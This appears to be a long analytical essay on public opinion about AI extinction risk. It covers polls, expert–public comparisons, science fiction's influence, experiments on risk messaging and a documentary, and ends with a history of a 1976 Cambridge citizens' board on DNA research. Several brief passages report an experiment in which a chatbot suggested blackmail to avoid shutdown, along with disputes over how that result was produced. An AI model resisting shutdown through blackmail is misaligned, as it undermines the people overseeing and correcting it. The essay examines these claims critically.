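Pollsters rarely ask the public when the Singularity will come. They ask how people feel about AI, and in the United States those feelings are mostly negative. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a news story about the poll, described the risk of AI escaping control as "once the stuff of science fiction".

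Several polls that September asked about the end of humanity, but not in the same words:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Politico | How likely is it that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two thirds "moderate" or higher, including 17% "almost certain" |
| YouGov | Are you concerned about AI causing the end of humanity? | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

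These figures can't be compared directly with the 40% of AI authors who saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the questions were different, so they don't show that the public is more frightened than the experts. A "moderate" chance may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. Concern isn't an estimate of probability either. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% would have good reason to be very concerned, and so would an engineer who applied Price's limit.

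The 17% who are almost certain hold roughly the same view as Yampolskiy, whom Field uses to mark one end of the range of expert opinion. About one American in six therefore holds an extreme view that has little support among experts. The 22% who told Politico's pollsters that the risk was very small or nonexistent agree with LeCun.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. The more common worry differs from the threat in *The Terminator*, where Skynet acts without human control once the war begins. Such films may still have some influence, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Together, the results suggest that many people who fear AI itself are more afraid of the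 people who use it.

The fear of extinction has also begun to divide people politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. Since then, the figure has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly moved among conservatives. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Polls can't show the cause, but many people seem to be learning what to think from their own political side. If evidence about AI had persuaded people directly, one would expect it to have persuaded conservatives too.

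American opinion is also unusual. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Gault (2026) noted in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Anyone who wants humanity's consent, not just America's, would find a more favourable public elsewhere. It would be hard to blame Hollywood for the difference without knowing how many of its films each country watches.

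### How a middle answer changes the result

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen participants. It leaves out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

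All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the answers available:

| Survey (2026) | Negative | Positive | Middle answer offered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% more harm than good | 34% more good than harm | No |
| Gallup, May | Nearly 40% more harm than good | 9% | Yes |
| Pew, June | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned | Yes |

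Negative answers outnumber positive ones by about 1.6 to 1 in the Quinnipiac poll and by nearly 6 to 1 in the Pew poll. Both surveys are sound, but a campaigner could cite Pew to claim that almost nobody likes AI, and a company could cite Quinnipiac to claim that a third of the country does.

The Quinnipiac and Gallup polls asked about much the same thing, two months apart. The positive share was about three quarters lower in the poll that offered a middle answer, "both", while the negative share was less than a third lower. Differences in the samples and the wording may explain part of this. But the results suggest that many of AI's supporters hold their view weakly and choose "both" when they can, and that its critics are more settled.

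Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that around a fifth of respondents say they are not sure when asked some questions about AI. Her team also avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias". Pollsters who follow this sensible rule can't ask the public about instrumental convergence, so their polls measure how people feel about AI far better than what people think it will do.

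Pew Research Center has asked people almost every year since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, although AI has improved a great deal. The share who were more excited has halved, from 18% to 9%. In Gallup's polls, by contrast, attitudes improved for two years before turning negative again in 2026, according to Semafor.

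### Experts and the public on the same statements

A comparison between experts and the public is fair only if both answer the same questions. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, came close to this with 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from creating jobs to seeing humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be good or bad.

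The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, on which zero is neutral:

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The public expected less of AI than the experts did, and thought it would be more dangerous and less useful. Even the experts' overall judgement was slightly below neutral. Respondents answered on a six-point scale, and each step on that scale equals 40 of the points reported here. The two groups were therefore less than half a step apart on likelihood, risk and overall value, and about half a step apart on benefit.

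The public and the experts agreed fairly well about which developments were more likely than others, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 71 statements. But they differed on some, including those closest to a film plot. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity and that people would lose control of it. The experts thought it more likely that AI would improve health, favour certain groups of people and become humorous.

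This is the pattern one would expect if science fiction had shaped the public's expectations, if news reports had, or if the experts were too relaxed about their own field. The public also rated personal loneliness as a likelier result of AI than the experts did, which stories about killer robots would not obviously explain. The study included no question about what people had watched, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

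The groups differed in age and gender as well as expertise. The experts had a median age of 36.5 and 78% of them were men, while the public had a median age of 51 and was about evenly split between men and women. Brauner and colleagues found the experts through their own contacts and public email lists, and 11 of the 119 experts claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Part of the gap between the groups' views may reflect age, gender and the choice to work on AI rather than expertise.

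Brauner and colleagues also found that the public's average likelihood ratings varied less from statement to statement than the experts' did, and took this as a sign that experts have a more finely graded view. But random answers could also produce this pattern. If some members of the public answer at random, their answers average out near the middle on every statement, which pulls the group's averages together. This would happen even if informed members of the public held views as finely graded as the experts'.

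When judging whether AI was good or bad overall, experts gave perceived benefit about three times as much weight as perceived risk, while the public gave it only about twice as much. No measurement could show which weighting is right. If a company's engineers decide for everyone whether a system is worth its dangers, they will give those dangers less weight than most people would like, even when they and the public agree on the facts.

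The German answers also show that people's feelings about a future reveal little about whether they expect it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same public survey, found that perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96% of the variation in how good or bad the 71 developments seemed. How likely people thought the developments were made no significant difference. A poll that finds dread of AI therefore does not by itself show that people expect what they dread. The Hungarian students who could describe a robot takeover without expecting one were apparently not unusual.

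### What the builders of AI read

All these comparisons assume that experts are more realistic about AI than the public. But if experts also got their picture of AI from novels, the gap might only be a difference between two groups influenced by fiction.

The historian Jill Lepore thinks that technology industry leaders read a lot of science fiction and misunderstand it. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) traces a fantasy in which machines owned by corporations replace government by consent. In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she said that these men like the rockets and robots of Robert Heinlein and Asimov but never read Octavia Butler, Le Guin or Ted Chiang. She recommends E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in separate cells, rely on a machine for everything they need, and die when it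 breaks down.

Lepore is especially interested in who gave the robots so much power, a question that robot stories tend to skip. *The Terminator*, for example, covers the handover in a few lines of dialogue. On this reading, the genre's popular works leave out the part of the story in which voters could still do something. The leaders of AI companies were arguing about a similar question in November 2026.

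Lepore also repeats Chiang's argument that corporations already behave like the paperclip machine, pursuing a single goal without pity or remorse. Chiang suspects that executives imagine AI behaving this way because their own companies do. Lepore adds that there is no particular reason to expect it of real machines, except that people who run such corporations are programming them. That is a large exception, because if companies build AI that behaves as they do, Chiang's explanation of the fear is also a reason to share it.

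Lepore's evidence about reading habits is thin, consisting mostly of what a few famous men have said they like. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, in a review quoted by Book Marks, found her book vivid but called it "selective narrative history". Grba's survey lists Le Guin among the writers who inspired scientists and engineers. Asimov wrote about robots' failures as well as their promise. In "Runaround", for example, the robot Speedy gets stuck circling a selenium pool.

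Still, plenty of anecdotes link science fiction to the people developing AI. Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, notes that Altman referred to the film *Her*, a romance between a man and an AI, when OpenAI introduced a new version of ChatGPT. He adds that AI researchers keep joking nervously about creating Skynet. Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) reports that Musk, whose companies build rockets and AI, told American military leaders in January that he wanted to "make Star Trek real".

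An opinion essay in Scientific American accused technology billionaires of having "mistaken cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map". It quoted a 2021 joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. The joke is unfair to people who took such a warning seriously and went into AI safety as a result. Fiction has influenced both them and the people the joke mocks, and the two groups can't be distinguished by their favourite books.

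Executives' speeches are also poor evidence of what the thousands of researchers who publish papers think. Some of these researchers contrast their views with what the films show. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that AI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another complained that one of the texts reminded them of Kurzweil's extrapolations. Field suspects that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as *The Terminator*, are one reason experts have paid so little attention to the technical arguments. If so, the films have misled some experts into complacency, which is the mistake that Eden found among critics of the Singularity.

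A better study would survey a random sample of AI researchers about the science fiction they read before entering the field, and compare their answers with their estimates of risk. It should also survey people in another technical profession, such as bridge engineers, to check whether science fiction is any more popular among AI researchers.

Fiction may also influence AI without first influencing people's beliefs. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, including stories about AI. Finn argues that as a result "stories about what AI *might be* shape what AI *actually becomes*". He notes that models readily take on different characters when a user sets the scene, and that Anthropic has trained some of its models on invented stories in which AI assistants give good advice in difficult situations.

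If Finn is right, Yudkowsky's rule that films are not evidence needs a small exception. The plot of *The Terminator* was not evidence about real machines in 1984, because no real machine had learned from it. But a model trained on thousands of retellings might imitate Skynet as a result. Even if a model can play Skynet on request, it might not act that way unprompted, with real consequences, so researchers would have to test this. They could train otherwise identical models with and without the stories and compare their behavior, which is a cleaner experiment than anyone can run on people who grew up with the films.

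## How warnings and campaigns change public opinion

People who fear that AI will escape human control have taken their case to the public in articles, videos, lectures and, in 2026, a feature film. They hope to inform the public, but their critics think they mostly frighten people or distract them from the harm that AI is already doing. Several studies have measured how warnings affect people who hear them, though campaigners ran some of these studies.

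### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The "distraction hypothesis" is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. In a 2023 editorial, which Price quotes, *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender accused "AI doomers" of promoting a fantasy and asked policymakers to focus on real harms, such as heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

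Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered their predictions, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across topics, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

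The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points.

One result did favour the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look true by chance even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the difference was just short of significant. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. A drop of up to about 0.2 points is therefore still possible, but one of 0.42 is unlikely.

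Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people were "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings don't quite support this. Participants rated present harms as more likely, which is unsurprising because those harms are already happening, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

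Ratings also have no fixed total, so a person can raise one without lowering another. Attention is more limited, and a minister who spends an hour on extinction can't spend the same hour on biased welfare software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, therefore treats the result as evidence against the idea that warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding and regulation.

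According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), critics making one version of that wider claim would need to show that hype and investment in AI grew, that talk of extinction caused the growth, and that the growth drew attention away from present harms. The paper argues that the second step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. Time spent on extinction might also replace time spent on a subject unrelated to AI, or lead officials to look at AI's other harms as well. Researchers could investigate by comparing the parliamentary time and grant money given to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023.

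### What one article or video does

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, surveyed ten groups of 50 American or Dutch people in December 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated the chance again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

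That is a modest change. Someone whose own estimate moved that far would have multiplied the odds by about 1.6, treating the article as 0.7 bits of evidence, compared with two bits for the expert in Goldman's example. The change may be a reasonable response to a new argument, and the argument was new to most of these people. When the researchers first asked for three events that could cause human extinction, only about 7% mentioned AI.

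However, the study had no control group. People who answer the same question twice, with a warning in between, can guess which way the researchers expect their answers to change. Spending a few minutes thinking about extinction might also raise their estimates, whatever the article said. A comparison with a group that read about asteroids, for example, would have shown how much of the 6.8-point rise came from the arguments about AI.

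The Observatory didn't check how long the effect lasted either. In earlier research it cited, about half of such effects persisted, which would leave a rise of 3.4 points. One reader warned that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are unusually liberal and educated. Hoes and Gilardi used Prolific too, but balanced their samples for ideology and gender.

The Observatory also reported that 40% of participants had become more aware of the danger, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. This measure leaves out anyone who ranked AI lower or stopped mentioning it. If people answered carelessly, so that 30% moved up and 30% moved down by chance, 30% would still be counted as more aware.

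A follow-up in April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven articles and videos on 350 Americans. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average estimate by 11 points, more than any other item. On the "awareness" measure, *The Economist* scored highest, at 52%, and two items from Fox News scored lowest, at about 30%. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, compared with under 60% for Fox. Participants may have weighed the source as well as the argument, which is sensible if they trust the right sources. But the items also differed in length and content.

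By then, 12.3% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing anything, up from 6.9% in December. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%. The release of ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed may explain the increase, though the earlier survey included Dutch people and the later one did not. If the coverage was responsible, its effect lasted after people stopped reading.

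*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment in which Johanna, an Oxford master's student, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles: a frightening one, a hopeful one, or one that moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised the share who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% in the control group to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

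But all three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI, and the frightening one had no advantage. The hopeful one did at least as well as the others, partly because it made regulation sound more effective. A campaigner can therefore frighten people more without winning more of them over to a policy. Johanna used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also admitted testing too many things at once.

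*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which some participants read a "doomsday" packet about AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that anyone could test AI systems for safety. The evidence for the change in views about society was very strong: the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had shifted than if it hadn't. Views on whether AI would replace workers, and on how much responsibility its users and developers bear, hardly changed. This suggests that the packet did more than put people in a gloomy mood, which would probably have made them more pessimistic about jobs too.

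### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard. He made his case for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience had 13 minutes for questions.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

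The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could only jump from the middle of "40–60%" to the middle of "60–80%". A few people moving from below 60% to above it may have been enough to raise the median by 20 points. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

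| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The final figure of 70% is almost no evidence of what the wider public thinks, because these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Self-selection matters less for the change during the evening, which was measured by comparing each person's answers before and after the talk. But newcomers who choose such a talk may be more willing to believe it than newcomers who stay at home. Another 40 people answered only the first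 survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the average rise is too large.

Kestin and Soares took the results as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Someone who knows little about a subject should change her mind more than an expert when she hears a good argument, but a gullible newcomer would do the same, and would probably also feel surer afterwards. The experts, like the specialists who read short texts for Field, may have held steady either because they had already taken the arguments into account or because they were too attached to their views to reconsider.

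### Which messages move people to act

Soares talks about extinction because he thinks it is the truth. A campaigner who mainly wants new laws may prefer another subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they could not give every message a high score.

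Jobs came first, children second, and extinction last. Extinction ranked higher among people aged 18 to 24, but still only fourth.

Four campaigners wrote the paper, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their result is inconvenient for people who want to talk about extinction, so there is no obvious reason to suspect them of distorting it. But the test measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone then signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Finishing first or last of six therefore doesn't show whether a message persuades people or moves them to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled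 down the average for mental health.

The paper argues that three years of extinction warnings had failed to mobilise the public, partly because people tend to avoid thinking about death, though it notes that nobody has tested this explanation directly for AI. Less than a year later, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a public panic about extinction, so the subject can hold people's attention in some circumstances.

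Some campaigners suggest that warnings about AI risk have backfired. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports, citing Seismic, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while such warnings increased. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which also cites Seismic, says that concern held steady at around 60%. The surveys probably asked different questions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the reported fall is poor evidence that warnings backfire.

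Passing AI laws may not require convincing people to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people supported six AI policies whether or not they had this worry. Engagious also tried to persuade them to worry by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Citing the heads of AI companies could therefore widen the partisan divide.

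Campaigners also have to get people to watch. ControlAI, a British group, received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to the Inquirer, but 1.6 million for one that it paid an established YouTuber to make. Another YouTuber, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. Bostrom's good-story bias evidently affects factual videos as well as films. If campaigners keep using whatever attracts the most viewers, the public will hear most about the dangers that make the most eye-catching titles.

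### A film-maker asks the experts

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* reached cinemas in March 2026 and Netflix by September. In it, Daniel Roher, a non-expert who directed the film with Charlie Tyrell, tries to work out which experts to believe. He is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He first interviews people who expect disaster, including Yudkowsky, and panics. His wife asks him to find some hope, so he talks to optimists, who promise cures and abundance. He then hears from critics who focus on the harms AI already causes, and finally questions Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Zuckerberg declined to take part, and Musk agreed but did not turn up.

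Zvi Mowshowitz's *Movie Review* calls Roher's film "a brilliant piece of work". Roher believes whoever is in front of him, but Mowshowitz considered this a strength because the film doesn't hide it. Both people who fear extinction and people who want faster progress praised the film. Mowshowitz also noticed that the optimists hardly answered the case for extinction and mostly pointed out that earlier technologies had turned out well. A lay viewer could notice this too by applying Anderson's test of whether someone answers critics. However, she would be judging only the optimists Roher chose and the parts of their interviews he kept, and Mowshowitz accepts that there are better arguments against extinction than those in the film.

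Roher asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Yudkowsky says he won't, while the optimists say there has never been a better time. This is a clever question for a novice to ask because the answer shows whether experts live by what they say, though it doesn't show whether they are right.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt was much less impressed. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* accuses the film of giving baseless claims the same weight as well-supported ones. This is unconvincing as an objection to including any warnings of extinction, because in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Weiss-Blatt is more convincing about the facts that Roher didn't check. He asks whether anybody taught a model made by Anthropic to blackmail people,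 and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish says it "learned to do that on its own". According to Weiss-Blatt, the experimenters had put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Harari left out the same kind of detail when he told the story of GPT-4 and the captcha.

Weiss-Blatt also objects to the role of Tristan Harris, who appears as a moderate between the two camps and ends the film with a call to action. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly to coordinate messages about extinction risk. That funding is relevant to judging his independence. The center's page about the film, *The AI Doc*, invites viewers to join a "Human Movement", so the film is also part of a campaign.

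The linguist Emily Bender appears in the film and disliked it. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) complain that it lets both doomsayers and enthusiasts exaggerate what AI can do. They also noticed that when Roher supposedly seeks out new people to reconcile the extremes, many of the clips come from interviews viewers have already seen. The order in which he seems to change his mind therefore comes partly from the editing.

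Other reviewers judged the documentary mainly as a way to start a conversation. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, liked that it raised questions without settling them, but wanted more about who could afford AI's benefits. Siskind and Gormely (2026), in *The One Movie You Have to See*, recommended it to everyone who works for Congress.

After all his interviews for *The AI Doc* (2026), Roher told Democracy Now! in October, "I'm really scared". His fear isn't evidence about AI, and the reviews don't show how the film affects audiences. Researchers could test that by showing some viewers a version in which the optimists speak first. If viewers of both versions believed whichever side they had heard last, the film would have influenced them without helping them judge.

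### Learning or suggestibility

People who change their estimate of AI risk after reading an article or watching a film may have learned something, or they may be agreeing with the last person they heard. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* offers some evidence for both. In four small polls, which the organisation calls "scrappy", about 570 Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again.

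One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The poll presented the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants found this argument the third most compelling, but it was among the three worst at raising their estimates. The other arguments that the organisers considered weak also did badly.

In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. In an earlier version that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Estimates also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button, and were much lower with buttons.

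The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested that it may have pulled participants' estimates down, because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe and participants had started with an average of 24%. They could have drifted towards a number they had just seen, as people often do, or they could have deferred to experts, as Huemer recommends. Both would change the estimates in the same way.

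A study designed to separate learning from suggestibility would have to vary things that affect them differently:

| What researchers vary | If people are learning | If people are suggestible |
|---|---|---|
| A sound argument or a flawed one with the same tone and conclusion | The sound one has more effect | Both have about the same effect |
| A second article that only repeats the first | Little further change | Another rise |
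| Which side speaks last | The same final estimate | The last side wins |
| A correction of a false claim in the article | The estimate moves back | The estimate stays where it was |

It would be especially revealing to test how readers respond to repetition. If every article multiplied the odds by 1.6, as the Observatory's did on average, ten articles making the same argument would take a reader from 13.5% to about 95%. She would be treating one argument as ten independent pieces of evidence, like a novice who counts each follower of Goldman's guru as independent support for the guru's view.

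Researchers would need to assign people to each version at random, include a group that read about something else, and question everyone again after six months. They should ask people to explain their estimates as well as repeat them, because people can hold on to a mistake for decades, so giving the same estimate again doesn't prove they learned anything.

Agreeing on which arguments are flawed would be the hardest part. If people who fear extinction decided, they might classify every doubter's argument as flawed, and their opponents might do the reverse. Factual claims would be easier to agree on. For example, researchers could give one group Ladish's account of the blackmail experiment and another group the same account with a mention of the hundreds of prompts. People who were learning should find the fuller version less alarming.

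## What happened when lay people took part in technical decisions

Most participants in the experiments on AI warnings spent only a few minutes with an article or a video. In 1976, a small group of residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent about a hundred hours deciding whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could safely do a new kind of genetic research in a crowded city. The city then wrote most of their conclusions into law.

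### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In recombinant DNA research, scientists put DNA from one organism into another, such as an animal gene into a bacterium. Some biologists feared engineered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this work at P3, the second strictest of four containment levels.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called public hearings and compared the research to *Frankenstein*. According to GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), he insisted that this was no joke. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a record of the hearings, he tells Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because lay people would not understand their abbreviations. Science for the People,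 a left-wing group of scientists worried about the research, reported in *Current Opinion* that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause in the riskier experiments. The council also asked for a review board. As with Reagan and *WarGames*, a story helped raise the question, and other people then looked for evidence.

James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose the board. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He also rejected a board of scientists. The council faced the question only because scientists disagreed, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not already taken a side. Hardwig would have told a lay person in this position to suspend belief, but the city had to allow or forbid the laboratory.

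Sullivan named nine people, whose occupations Cramer listed in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. They included a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None had done research in biology, according to Cambridge Day. But they were not a random sample of the city, and several knew more about disease than most of their neighbours. They weren't all neutral. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes one member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, as aligned with Science for the People.

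The board met twice a week and worked like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the new federal guidelines, with some extra precautions, such as requiring P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then voted unanimously to make almost all the recommendations law. The new rules also put laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees, alongside the scientists.

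In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton found that scientists on both sides admired the board's work. George Wald, who opposed the research, praised its "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed, though he thought the extra precautions would have been enough for more dangerous experiments. Wald's praise is better evidence that the process was fair, because the decision went against him.

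The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, said its main precaution, the rule about weakened bacteria, came from a study at the University of Michigan. So the members compared safeguards that experts had already proposed and chose a stricter set than the federal government had. That is much easier than designing safeguards, and it may be the most anyone can expect of lay people after a hundred hours.

It is harder to say whether they reached the right answer. Later in 1977, scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous one, which supports the decision to let the research go ahead. But Cambridge Day notes that supporters of the research had the more polished argument as well as the better data. Goldman warned that novices can mistake polish for knowledge, and one case isn't enough to tell whether the data or the polish persuaded the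 board's members. George Church, a geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard at the time, complained to the Crimson that almost all the discussion was about accidents and that people ignored the possibility of deliberate misuse.

### What the scientists had decided at Asilomar

Biologists had already held their own meeting on these dangers in February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that about 150 molecular biologists attended, all by invitation. Paul Berg, who drew up the final list, had helped to start the controversy by planning an experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference was over.

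Science for the People sent an open letter saying that scientists could not regulate this work wisely alone and that the public had to take part. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. A panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on having a say, but according to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. On the last morning they voted on a statement that the organisers had written overnight. Only four or five people opposed it, and one of them protested that he had not seen the final wording.

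Asilomar and the Cambridge board both concluded that most of the research could go ahead if the precautions matched the danger. The scientists deserve some credit, since they had voluntarily paused some of their own experiments while they worked out the rules. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) notes that people still celebrate Asilomar as a model of scientific self-regulation.

Only specialists could have sorted the experiments by their possible danger, and even they were working partly outside their own field. When a critic asked members of one panel how much experience they had with bacteria that cause epidemics, the members sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little. Many molecular biologists used bacteria as tools and had learned little about how germs spread.

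But the people at Asilomar did not ask who would live next to the laboratories. Cambridge residents asked about old sewers, the technicians who would handle the bacteria, and private companies, which the federal guidelines did not cover. The board also wrote that its mixed membership had protected it from an "empathy factor", meaning sympathy for scientists who might lose money or leave the city if it banned their work. Scientists judging their own work could hardly have avoided such sympathy.

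The Cambridge board still depended on Asilomar. The federal guidelines it made stricter drew largely on the scientists' discussions there, and without those guidelines the board would have had no rules to tighten. Its success therefore supports adding lay people to an expert process but doesn't show that they could replace one.

### Strict rules and a biotechnology boom

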